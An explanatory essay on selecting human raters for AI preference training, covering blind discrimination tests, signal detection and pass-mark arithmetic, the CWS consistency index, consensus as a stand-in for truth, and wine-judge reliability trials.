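# Blind discrimination tests for choosing the human raters who train AI

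## Why raters need testing, and what a blind test asks of them

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train them to predict text and then adjust them using human judgments. People called raters read two answers to the same request and record which one is better. Their recorded choices are called preference data. The adjusted system depends on those choices, so it matters whether raters can tell good work from bad. One way to find out is a blind discrimination test, in which the examiner removes every label and the rater has to tell expert work from an imitation, or good work from worse. An imitation resembles the expert's work but lacks the skill behind it or contains a deliberate fault.

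### How a rater's choice becomes training

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank the system's outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings where several raters saw the same outputs. Third, they use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second AI model that scores any output. Finally, they adjust the original system so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

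Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave raters for the chip maker Nvidia instructions with an example in which a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One answer is that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the other is that England won on 14 July in Berlin. In fact, Spain won on 14 July in Berlin. The first answer has two mistakes and the second has one, but the instructions rank the first higher because the user asked about the winner. A rater who counts errors gets this wrong, and so does one who doesn't follow football and doesn't look up the result (the instructions allow search engines but forbid chatbots).

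Raters on that project marked each pair on a six-point scale, from −3 for "the first is much better" to +3 for "the second is much better", with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people marked each pair. The developers kept the three marks that were closest together and averaged them, but discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For example, marks of −2, −2 and −1 have an average that rounds to −2, a clear win for the first answer. If a fourth rater gave +2, the developers would discard that mark as an outlier, even if that rater was the only one who had checked the facts.

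The reward model then learns from the surviving verdicts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version. If the model scores answer A at *a* and answer B at *b*, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. For each recorded choice, the training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's chosen answer. The penalty is 0.13 if that answer led by two points and 2.13 if it trailed by two. Training lowers the penalty by raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected answer's.

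If the raters pick England, this arithmetic raises England's score whether or not England is the right answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence in a mistaken answer.

Training no longer depends entirely on human raters. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. In mathematics and some other fields, a program can check the answer, and developers also use AI models as judges in place of people. Human choices matter most where no automatic check exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of judging whether a story is engaging, which involves its pace, plot and creativity.

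### The selection problem

Suppose a company needs raters for answers about contract law, but nobody there knows the subject. Whoever does the hiring cannot tell whether a candidate's verdicts are sound, because that takes the skill the company is trying to hire. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume faced the same difficulty in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He had argued that the standard in the arts is the joint verdict of good critics, and then had to ask: "By what marks are they to be known? How distinguish them from pretenders?" He replied that these are questions of fact, to be argued like any other. That seems right, but the company still needs a way to establish the facts about its candidates.

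*On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of psychological research, treats this as the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they overlook incompetence in themselves and superior ideas in others. The natural workaround is to judge candidates by outward signs: how confident they are, what qualifications they hold, and how long they have done the work.

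Confidence is the most disputed of these. A speaker in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* described medical students who were getting Ds and Fs on exams but believed they were getting a B or B minus, while the best students slightly underrated themselves. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect, named after the two psychologists who described it in 1999. The physician Jeffrey Aronson thinks the effect is oversold. He argues that qualified experts assess themselves better than novices do, and that only about 5% of people are both unskilled and unaware of it. Even if he is right, a recruiter who sees only how confident candidates are cannot identify that 5%.

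The most direct evidence on qualifications and experience comes from Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*. They ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants introduced themselves, rated how well they and everyone else would do, and then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew. Participants' ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement), even in workshops where most people had met minutes earlier. But the ratings did not reliably track accuracy. Every group had someone who was consistently closer to the truth than most, but the others could not identify that person by reputation. Burgman and colleagues concluded that "the only way to identify them is to test participants".

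That claim is slightly stronger than their numbers support. In four of the six workshops, people with higher status did somewhat better on the first round of answers, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4. Groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to tell such a modest link from chance. Status is a weak guide, but perhaps not a worthless one. The workshops also tested how well people estimate quantities, which is a fairly different task from judging a piece of work.

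Other studies find that some credentials help. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about natural resource management. Academic title, employer and age made no clear difference, but those who had published at least one paper or technical report had a better sense of how uncertain they should be. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, clinicians with a relevant formal qualification reached 85% accuracy, against 73.1% for those with short work experience. Qualification and self-confidence both predicted accuracy, but years of work did not.

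A credential, then, can help predict how well someone will rate, and how much it helps probably depends on how closely the training matches the task. For a new rating task, nobody knows in advance how much it will help. Finding out requires testing people with and without the credential, and the results are a better guide to those people's ability than the credential is.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, because people who share a misconception can also agree with one another. Wang and colleagues report agreement of about 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they measured it after discarding the marks that disagreed most. *Who's the Best?* (2014), a paper on expertise, compares a judge to a measuring instrument and separates three properties of a good one. Discrimination is responding differently to different things, consistency is responding alike to the same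 thing when it comes back, and validity is measuring what the instrument is meant to measure. Validity is the hardest to check because it requires a true answer to compare with. A blind test supplies a limited kind of true answer, since the examiner knows who made each item or where the fault is.

### The forms of the test

The test has to be blind because labels influence judgment. Alexander's *Is Wine Fake?* describes an experiment in which researchers poured wine into bottles with other wines' labels. Even drinkers who had completed a tasting course gave verdicts that matched the label rather than the wine.

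In the simplest form of the test, the judge sees two items and picks the expert's. They might be two reviews of the same contract, one by a practising lawyer and one by a student who has copied the lawyer's manner. The judge must choose one (a forced choice), so someone with no skill will be right half the time. Of the forms the test can take, this is the closest to a rater's daily work.

The examiner can instead hand over items one at a time and ask for a label. At the annual wine-tasting match between Oxford and Cambridge, competitors taste six wines blind, and Alexander reports that the top scorers named the grape and the country for four of them. Labelling is harder than choosing from a pair because the judge has nothing to compare the item with. It is also harder to score when the only labels are "expert" and "imitation", because a judge who calls everything expert will identify every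 expert item correctly while missing every imitation.

A third design uses three items, two of them alike. The judge might get two glasses from one bottle and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. A judge who guesses will be right one time in three. The judge doesn't need to know what the difference is or which wine is better, so the design tests only whether the judge can tell the wines apart.

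Hidden repeats, in which a judge unknowingly scores the same item more than once, measure consistency. Robert Hodgson, whose work Alexander summarises, used them to test judges at wine competitions. Their scores for the same wine differed by about four points on average, in competitions where most scores fall between 80 and 100. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require a known correct answer, but a judge who gave every wine 90 would pass without being able to tell the wines apart.

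In the last form, the planted fault, the examiner puts a known error into a piece of work and checks whether the judge finds it. Hume tells a similar story, borrowed from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron, and the others laugh at both. When the cask is emptied, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the men's taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but much harder to prove. A test for raters might plant a wrong date in a history answer. A fair test also includes items without faults, because otherwise a judge who complains about everything will look perceptive.

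### From passing the test to judging quality

A company that hires raters on their test results is relying on an argument with several parts:

1. In the test, the expert's work is better than the imitation, in the respects that matter for the rating job.
2. Nothing except its quality gives the expert's work away.
3. The judge picks the expert's work more often than guessing would explain.
4. So the judge is responding to quality.
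5. The judge can and will do the same with the outputs that need rating, including those where the gap is smaller.
6. So the judge can judge the quality of those outputs.

The score shows only that the judge did better than guessing, and the number of trials needed to show this can be calculated. Anything else it shows about the judge depends on how the examiner chose the items.

The argument fails if a judge passes by relying on surface cues, features that reveal where an item came from but have no bearing on how good it is. This can happen in RewardBench, a test that shows a reward model two answers and checks whether it scores the better one higher. Wang and colleagues note that in its mathematics questions, the better answers put the result in a typeset box, while the worse ones put it after a heading. A model could pass these questions by scoring boxed answers higher. By 2025 the best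 models scored above 95% on RewardBench. The best earlier model had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench, a replacement that avoids some of these giveaways, and 56.1% on its hard questions. RM-Bench is also more difficult, so the boxes cannot explain the whole difference.

Human raters can be swayed in the same way. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the features that influence them. If the expert items in a test happen to be longer, a rater who always picks the longer answer will get full marks and then bring the same habit to the preference data. Examiners can match items for length, layout and other cues, but only those they have noticed.

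A good judge can also fail if the imitation is as good as the original. In 1976 the wine merchant Steven Spurrier had French experts blind-taste leading French wines against wines from California, which then had no great reputation. Californian wines came first among both the reds and the whites. An examiner who had treated the French wines as the expert work and the Californian ones as imitations would have marked these experts down, though the experts may well have been right. We cannot tell from a poor score alone whether a judge missed a real difference or looked carefully and found none.

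Planted faults help with both problems. The faulty copy is worse because the examiner made it so, and the two items are otherwise identical, which leaves few cues to exploit. A judge who catches the faults and fails only on skilled imitations is probably competent. But the test is narrow, which makes it weaker evidence of how well someone will do the job. Examiners can plant only faults they have thought of, and someone who can taste iron in a cask may still be unable to rank two sound wines.

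### Origin, quality and liking

"Who made this?", "Which is better?" and "Which do I like?" are separate questions, and a judge can be good at answering one and bad at answering another. The Oxford and Cambridge tasters could often tell where a wine came from, but that doesn't show they could tell which of two wines was better or which one people would enjoy more. Alexander cites an analysis of 6,175 blind tastings in which ordinary drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. He also admits that he sometimes prefers pizza from a greasy place down the street to pizza from a fancy restaurant that charges twice as much, and he doesn't see any fraud in that.

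The questions differ in what makes an answer wrong. An answer about origin can be checked against a record. An answer about quality has to be checked against some standard outside the judge, such as a known fault or a later outcome. On liking, Hume reports the view that "all sentiment is right", since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. He himself thought it nonsense to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, but he accepted that some preferences between works of real merit are blameless and that nobody can settle them.

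Wang and colleagues instruct raters to judge mainly on quality, weighing overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters may follow their own taste in length or complexity only when the answers tie on everything else. But the data don't show whether a rater chose a long answer because they judged it better or just because they like long answers.

Which question matters depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then the obvious test is whether they agree with the designers. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is true, and then it makes sense to test their skill. Or they may have a say because they represent the public. A skill test would then do harm, because it would remove people whose claim to be heard does not depend on skill.

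Even asking raters which text they like assumes that they have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot, and that developers should check for this before combining answers. A hidden repeat of the question can help them check, even though the question has no right answer. If a rater prefers the first of two poems on Monday and the second on Thursday, either choice may be sincere, but a reward model trained on only one of them will treat it as a settled preference.

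## How to score one rater: guessing, test length and consistency

A rater's score on a blind test depends on luck and habit as well as skill. Psychologists who study hearing and memory have separated the three for decades, and their arithmetic works just as well for raters. The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how long a test has to be.

### Labelling one item at a time

Suppose an examiner shows two raters 100 expert items and 100 imitations, one at a time, and asks whether each is the expert's. Ana says "expert" to 69 of the expert items and 31 of the imitations. Ben says it to 93 of the expert items and 69 of the imitations. Ana labels 69% of the items correctly and Ben labels 62%. Ana may not be the better judge, though, because Ben says "expert" far more readily than she does, and that habit might explain the whole difference.

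Signal detection theory assumes that the judge's impression of quality varies from item to item, so a few imitations seem excellent and a few expert items seem poor. To a judge with any skill, expert items seem better on average. The judge labels an item "expert" when the impression is above a certain threshold. A lower threshold produces more hits (expert items labeled "expert") but also more false alarms (imitations labeled "expert").

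The measure of skill is d′, pronounced "d-prime". It is the distance between the average impression from expert items and the average impression from imitations, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the impressions, but the examiner can work out the distance from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. A proportion of 50% sits at 0, 84% at about 1 and 16% at about −1. Ana's d′ is 0.50 − (−0.50), or about 1. Ben's is 1.48 − 0.50, which is also about 1. They tell the items apart equally well, but Ben has a lower threshold.

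According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, d′ is unaffected by the judge's leaning toward one answer only if the judge's impressions are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of item. A judge who gets every expert item right has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual fix is to count half an item as wrong, so that a perfect record on 10 expert items becomes 95% and a perfect record on 50 becomes 99%.

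The equal-spread condition can fail badly. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical people, Tim and John, who see 1,000 objects and later have to pick them out from a set that also contains 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 of the old objects but also claims to recognise 500 new ones. John recognises 800 old objects and claims only 150 new ones. John's d′ is 1.9 and Tim's is 1.3, and the other common measures also favour John. Yet Tim has the better memory, which a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot reveal. If he were as cautious as John, he would claim 850 old objects and 100 new ones, beating John on both counts.

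An examiner who has to use single items can ask raters how sure they are of each label. The examiner can then calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of confidence and check whether the spreads are equal. But Brady and colleagues think most memory researchers should show two items and ask which one the person has seen. This advice suits tests of raters even better, since raters spend their working day comparing pairs.

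### Why pairs are easier to score

A judge who sees an expert item beside an imitation doesn't need a threshold, because he only has to pick the one that seems more expert. Ben's readiness to say "expert" no longer matters, since he has to say it exactly once per pair.

The two impressions differ by d′ on average. Because both of them vary, the difference varies more than either one does, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). The judge is right whenever the difference favours the expert's item, so

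proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is z in reverse and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1 gives Φ(0.71), or about 76%. Ana and Ben should each get about 76% of pairs right.

| d′ | Correct on single items, with a neutral threshold | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

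Testing with pairs removes one bias but allows another, a preference for one side. Stanislaw and Todorov say the score is free of bias only if the judge doesn't favour one of the alternatives in advance, and some raters may favour whichever answer is on the left. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1 and sees everything on the left as one standard deviation better than it is. She picks the expert's item 92% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. If the examiner puts it on each side equally often, she scores 71%, instead of the 76% she would score without the bias. If it is always on the left, she scores 92%, which overstates her ability. Examiners should therefore vary the position and compare the results for each side.

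Percentages from different designs are not comparable, even after allowing for guessing. In the odd-one-out test with three items, a judge with a d′ of 1 who doesn't know what kind of difference to look for will be right about 42% of the time, against 33% for a guesser. The standards body ASTM (2020) has a procedure for converting results from pairs, odd-one-out tests and single-item labelling to d′, a common scale. The procedure applies to one attribute at a time, such as sweetness. The quality of an essay or a contract review has many parts, and a rater may have a d′ of 2 for factual accuracy and 0 for style. A single d′ for that rater depends on which kinds of fault the examiner included.

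### Where to set the pass mark

Someone who guesses on 20 pairs will get 10 right on average, but some guessers will do much better. For a rater who is right with probability p on each pair, the chance of exactly k correct answers out of n is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. Adding up the chances for 15, 16 and so on up to 20 gives the probability of scoring at least 15. A guesser reaches that mark about 2% of the time, a rater who is right on 70% of pairs reaches it 42% of the time, and a rater who is right on 80% reaches it 80% of the time.

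The mark of 15 is conventional. The Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI) publishes the minimum scores that tasting panels need to call a result statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. AWRI's *Paired Preference* gives 15 out of 20 for tests in which tasters say which wine they prefer. AWRI's *Paired Comparison*, which covers tests with a known right answer, gives slightly lower marks at some test lengths, such as 13 out of 18 instead of 14. The marks are lower because only a high score counts as success on a test of skill, while a preference can be lopsided in either direction.

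Even if only 2% of guessers pass a test, they can make up a much larger share of those who pass, so a test that is good enough for one pool of applicants can be nearly useless for another. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are 80% raters and the other 900 can only guess. About 80 of the able raters and 19 of the guessers pass, so guessers are 19% of those who pass. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants had any ability, about 8 of them would pass alongside 20 guessers, and most of the people hired would be guessing.

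The company can raise the mark, lengthen the test or give a second test to those who pass. With 100 able raters and 900 guessers, the options compare as follows:

| Test | Able raters who pass | Guessers who pass | Guessers' share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs, pass mark 15 | 80 | 19 | 19% |
| 20 pairs, pass mark 17 | 41 | 1 | 3% |
| 40 pairs, pass mark 28 | 96 | 7 | 7% |
| 20 pairs, pass mark 15, then 20 new pairs, pass mark 13 | 78 | 2 | 3% |

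Raising the pass mark to 17 rejects nearly all the guessers, but also more than half of the able raters. Adding a second round is much more efficient. It loses only two more able raters than the original test, and because only about 100 people take it, the company needs about 22,000 judgments in total, compared with 40,000 if everyone were given 40 pairs.

### Telling a fair rater from a good one

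Many real applicants will be somewhere between able raters and guessers, and a short test is bad at ranking them. If a rater gets 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, or a d′ of about 0.3 to 2.

To tell a 70% rater from an 80% rater, the examiner needs enough pairs for a ten-point difference to stand out from chance. Under the usual convention, the examiner accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equal raters and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of pairs each rater has to judge is then about

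(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal curve and represent the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle term is the variability of the raters' answers, and the last is the squared difference between the two raters. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Comparing one rater with a fixed mark takes somewhat fewer pairs than comparing two raters, because luck doesn't affect the mark. With a mark near 75%, about 200 pairs are enough to tell a 70% rater from an 80% rater, with a 5% chance of error either way.

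That is a lot of unpaid work for an applicant, and a lot of test material to prepare. A company could instead use a short test to exclude guessers, then mix pairs with known answers into the paid work so that evidence on each rater builds up over weeks.

People who do well on a short test tend to do less well afterwards, because some of them were lucky. This may be one reason selection helps less than the scores suggest. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that choosing people by their screening scores improved accuracy only modestly on a realistic face-matching task. That task also differed from the screening tests, which is a separate reason to expect a smaller benefit.

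### Consistency without an answer key

Everything so far requires the examiner to know the right answers. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that these are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts there.

The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index does without right answers. It takes its name from the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau. To combine discrimination and consistency in one number, the examiner uses hidden repeats and compares how much a rater's scores vary between items with how much they vary when the same item comes back:

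CWS = mean square between items / mean square between repeats.

A mean square is a sum of squared differences, divided by a number that allows for how many items or repeats went into it. Here are three raters who score a poor, a middling and a good answer twice each, out of 10:

| Rater | Poor answer | Middling answer | Good answer | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 7 | 25 |
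| Dev | 4, 7 | 5, 3 | 8, 4 | 0.4 |
| Eve | 8, 7 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 25 |

Carla's average scores for the three answers are 2.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and her overall average is 5.17. The squared distances of the three averages from 5.17 add up to 12.67. Each average comes from two scores, so the examiner doubles this to 25.33, then divides by 2 (one less than the number of answers) to get a mean square between items of 12.67. Each of Carla's scores is half a point from her average for that answer, so each answer contributes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Dividing the total of 1.5 by the three answers gives a mean square for the repeats of 0.5. Her index is 12.67 / 0.5, or about 25.

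Dev has the same average as Carla, but he gave the good answer an 8 one time and a 4 the other. His mean squares are 2.17 between items and 4.83 between repeats, so his index is about 0.4. His scores are almost no help in telling which answer is better.

Eve's scores are Carla's in reverse. She rates the poor answer best and the good one worst, and she is exactly as consistent as Carla. The formula doesn't use the true order of the answers, so Eve also gets 25.

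That is why Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, call the index "necessary but not sufficient". Someone who judges well will get a high CWS, but so can someone who judges badly. Few raters will reverse the standards as Eve does. A more likely problem, which Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, is a judge who responds consistently to an irrelevant feature. If the three answers were 100, 250 and 400 words long, a rater who scored purely by length could produce Carla's numbers without reading them.

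Even an excellent judge will get a low index if the items are all about equally good, because the judge will score them alike. Raters can therefore be compared only if they have scored the same items and those items differ in quality. Luck can also raise the index on a short test. On a long test, a rater who scores at random will get an index near 1, but with only three items scored twice, random scores will produce an index above 9.5 about one time in twenty.

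Memory can also inflate the index. A rater who recognises a returning item and repeats the earlier score will look perfectly consistent. This seems to have happened in Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*. They asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various flying conditions, and the groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. In a second study, the researchers added a task to make the earlier scenarios harder to remember, and CWS was then related to flight experience. That study included only qualified pilots, however, so it didn't show that the revised test could distinguish pilots from geography students.

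For raters who choose between two answers, the examiner can show the same pair again with the positions swapped and count how often the rater picks the same answer. If a rater is right 80% of the time and each judgment is independent, the two choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A guesser's choices will match 50% of the time. But Eve's problem applies to pairs too, because a rater who is right only 20% of the time will also match on 68%, and one with a fixed misconception could match every time.

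### How well the index tracks real skill

Weiss and colleagues twice tested whether CWS ranks people in the right order by using it where the right answers were known.

In the first experiment, 20 college students added and multiplied two- and three-digit numbers in their heads. Each problem stayed on the screen for only three to five seconds, so the students had to estimate. They worked through 384 problems twice. Weiss and colleagues ranked the students by their average error and then by CWS, which does not use the right answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.46, where 1 would mean an identical order.

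In the second experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. Weiss and colleagues calculated CWS from how far each ball travelled, without using the position of the target. A good golfer should hit the ball further from the more distant points and about equally far each time from the same point. The correlation between the CWS ranking and the accuracy ranking was 0.68.

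These results are encouraging for an index that ignores the right answers, but the samples are tiny. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and 0.75 for the 20 students, and between about 0.2 and 0.9 for the 12 golfers. Even with a true correlation of 0.46, the index would rank many people in the wrong order. It also poorly reflected how hard the arithmetic problems were. One of the best students had a CWS of 17 when adding pairs of two-digit numbers and 41 when one of the numbers had three digits.

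Air traffic control is closer to the professional judgment that CWS is meant for. Weiss and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which CWS fell as the number of planes increased and rose with training. It kept rising after accidents and other errors had stopped falling. In *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, a report to the US Air Force, Weiss (2007) explains that experts make too few errors for an error count to separate them, while CWS uses aspects of performance that can be measured on every run. Researchers also found that, in realistic simulations, working controllers with higher CWS scores made fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart.

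The controllers' index depended on choosing the right thing to measure. Weiss and colleagues say the time a plane takes to cross the controller's sector "eventually came to be recognized" as the best choice. If researchers settled on it partly because it gave sensible results, those results are weaker evidence for the index. Someone who applies CWS to a new rating task won't have years of earlier simulations to help them choose what to measure.

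### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

In both experiments, Weiss and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They ranked people by how close they came to the group's average answer to each arithmetic problem, or to the average distance the group hit the golf ball from each starting point. This ranking correlated with true accuracy more strongly than CWS did, at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf.

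Based on these figures, a company could skip repeats and simply hire the raters who agree most with everyone else. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) supports this method. It combines a mathematical argument with data on cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge, and finds that people whose decisions resemble other people's tend to be more accurate.

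Weiss and colleagues themselves raise the objection that people may agree on poor answers. If most of the students had estimated 64 × 77 by rounding it to 60 × 80, which gives 4,800, a student who worked out the correct answer, 4,928, would be further from the group than the students who rounded.

For choices between two answers, it is possible to say exactly when agreement works. Suppose one rater is right with probability p, the others are each right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The rater will agree with any one of the others with probability

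pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If q is 0.7, an 80% rater agrees with the others 62% of the time and a guesser 50%, so agreement identifies the better rater. If q is 0.5, every rater agrees with the others half the time, so agreement can't distinguish good raters from bad ones. If q is 0.4 because the question misleads most people, the 80% rater agrees with the others 44% of the time, compared with 50% for the guesser and 52% for a typical 40% rater, so the method ranks the best rater last.

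So for choices between two answers, agreement is a good guide if most raters are right more often than not. More elaborate methods also depend on raters' competence. *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory* (Weller and Mann, 1997) estimates each rater's competence from the pattern of agreement and gives the more competent raters more weight. In 1,200 simulated data sets, the method gave accurate estimates when the raters were highly competent, even if they leaned towards one answer. This limits its usefulness, because a company that already knew its raters were highly competent would have less need of the estimates.

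Most of the students' answers and the golfers' putts were at least slightly off, but consensus works unusually well for arithmetic and putting because everyone is aiming at the same target and people's errors tend to cancel out. Raters who all prefer longer answers make the same error in the same direction, and averaging more of them doesn't remove it. To detect a shared error like this, an examiner needs at least a few items with known answers, including some that most people get wrong. The question about Euro 2024 is a reasonable model for these items. If most raters count errors, the one who follows the instructions will look like the outlier.

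## Wine and food tasters

Wine judging is one of the few professions that have let anyone test their members with hidden repeats, largely because of Robert Hodgson, a retired oceanography professor who runs a small winery in northern California. Storr reports in *Wine tasting* that Hodgson spent two years as a competition judge and was so bad at it that he told the chief judge he should quit. He later set out to measure how good the other judges were.

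### The California State Fair trials

The California State Fair has judged wine since 1854, and a medal there raises a winery's sales. Its judges include critics, sommeliers, academics and winemakers. From 2005 to 2008, Hodgson tested 65 to 70 of them a year, with the support of the chief judge, G.M. "Pooch" Pucilowski.

Pucilowski (2019) describes the method in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years*. Judges sat in small panels and received their wines in flights, sets of numbered glasses served together. In some flights, the staff filled three of each judge's glasses from the same bottle and placed them at random among the others. Each judge received four of these triplicates a year and scored every glass in silence before the panel discussed the wines. The judges knew they were being tested but not how.

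A judge's scores for the same wine typically differ by four points, the distance from a low silver medal to a high one. Alexander reports that about 10% of the judges gave every repeated wine the same medal each time. Another 10% sometimes gave one glass a gold and another glass of the same wine a bronze or worse. Pucilowski recalls judges who gave one glass of a Chardonnay a double gold and the other two glasses an average of silver minus and bronze plus.

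The 10% figure makes the judges look worse than they were, because giving all three glasses of a wine the same medal is a strict requirement. Suppose a judge's scores for the same wine have a standard deviation of two points, and each medal covers six points. A wine in the middle of the silver range will get silver for all three glasses about 65% of the time. A wine on the border between silver and gold will get the same medal for all three only 25% of the time. With two wines of each kind, this fairly steady judge would meet the requirement for all four about 3% of the time. The four-point difference is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the borders are. It is a big difference on a scale where most scores fall within 20 points.

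### Tired palates and similar wines

Judges may be inconsistent because the job is too hard for anyone. Pucilowski says they taste about 75 wines a day on average. Hodgson told Storr that the flights in his study had 30 wines, and a State Fair judge writing in *Wine competitions* calls flights of 30 or more routine. Pucilowski remembers flights of 6 to 14, with a few longer ones in the early years before the organisers limited the test flights to about 12. He doesn't compare results before and after the change, so we don't know how much the shorter flights helped. But in all the years of testing, no judge gave identical grades within all four triplicates.

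The order of the wines also affects their ratings. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reviews evidence that tasters favour wines at the start or end of a sequence, and that knowledgeable tasters do this more than novices. Judges have also told Bodington that they are tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweeter ones because it is refreshing. If so, two glasses from one bottle can taste different to the same judge, who may be reporting each experience accurately.

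That means the judge wasn't careless, but it doesn't make the medals more reliable. A winery whose entry came after a run of heavy reds still gets the wrong result. Fatigue also limits what a test can predict. Raters who take a 20-minute test when they are fresh may do worse after six hours of reading answers, so an examiner who wants to measure their performance in the sixth hour has to include test items in that hour.

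Similarity between the wines may also explain some of the judges' inconsistency, but not why the same wine got different scores. Wineries seldom enter wines they think are bad, so most entries may be close enough in quality for small errors to reorder them. Hodgson's data fit this explanation. According to Alexander, judges were most consistent about the worst wines, which they could apparently recognise every time, and least consistent near the top. They were therefore least dependable at picking out the best wines, which is the purpose of the competition.

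### Whether consistent judges stay consistent

Hodgson hoped that the most consistent tenth of the judges could teach the rest how they did it, but when he checked the top judges' results the following year, they had fallen back into the middle of the group. Pucilowski says that throughout the 8 to 10 years of testing, judges who reached the top 15% one year dropped out of it the next.

He concludes that there are no "Super Judges", but the evidence doesn't establish that. A judge with a 70% chance of reaching the top 15% in any one year would be far better than most, but would have only about a 6% chance of doing it eight years in a row. Each year's ranking also depended on just four wines, so luck would have reordered judges of similar ability. The results are what we'd expect if most judges were about equally good, but don't rule out a few who were somewhat better.

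The worst judges were easier to identify. Pucilowski says those in the bottom 15% tended to be there every year, though he gives no figures. This could happen if a few judges were much less consistent than everyone else, since a large gap shows up even on a short test. An employer who used hidden repeats would do better to turn away the lowest scorers than to pay extra for the highest.

### A test for accrediting judges

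Hodgson and Jin Cao then designed a formal test that is probably the closest precedent for testing raters before using them. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) assume that an expert will give similar scores to identical wines. The examiner first decides how many steps apart two scores can be, on the scale from no award to gold, and still count as similar. The strictest version allows only the same award each time, and looser versions allow neighbouring awards. Hodgson and Cao calculate how likely a judge is to pass each version by luck, so the examiner can see whether a real judge's record is better than luck would explain.

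As a simplified example, suppose a guesser gives each of four awards (none, bronze, silver and gold) equally often. Three glasses of one wine can receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of awards. All three awards are the same in four of these, so the guesser meets the strictest standard 4/64 of the time, or about 6%. In 22 of the 64, the awards are no more than one step apart. To find the chance of succeeding on all four wines, the examiner raises the chance for one wine to the fourth power.

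| Awards that count as similar | One wine | All four wines | At least three of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Up to one step apart | 34% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Up to two steps apart | 72% | 27% | 68% |

The middle standard looks sensible if the judge has to meet it on all four wines. It allows a judge's ratings of a wine to vary between silver and gold, and only about one guesser in 70 will pass.

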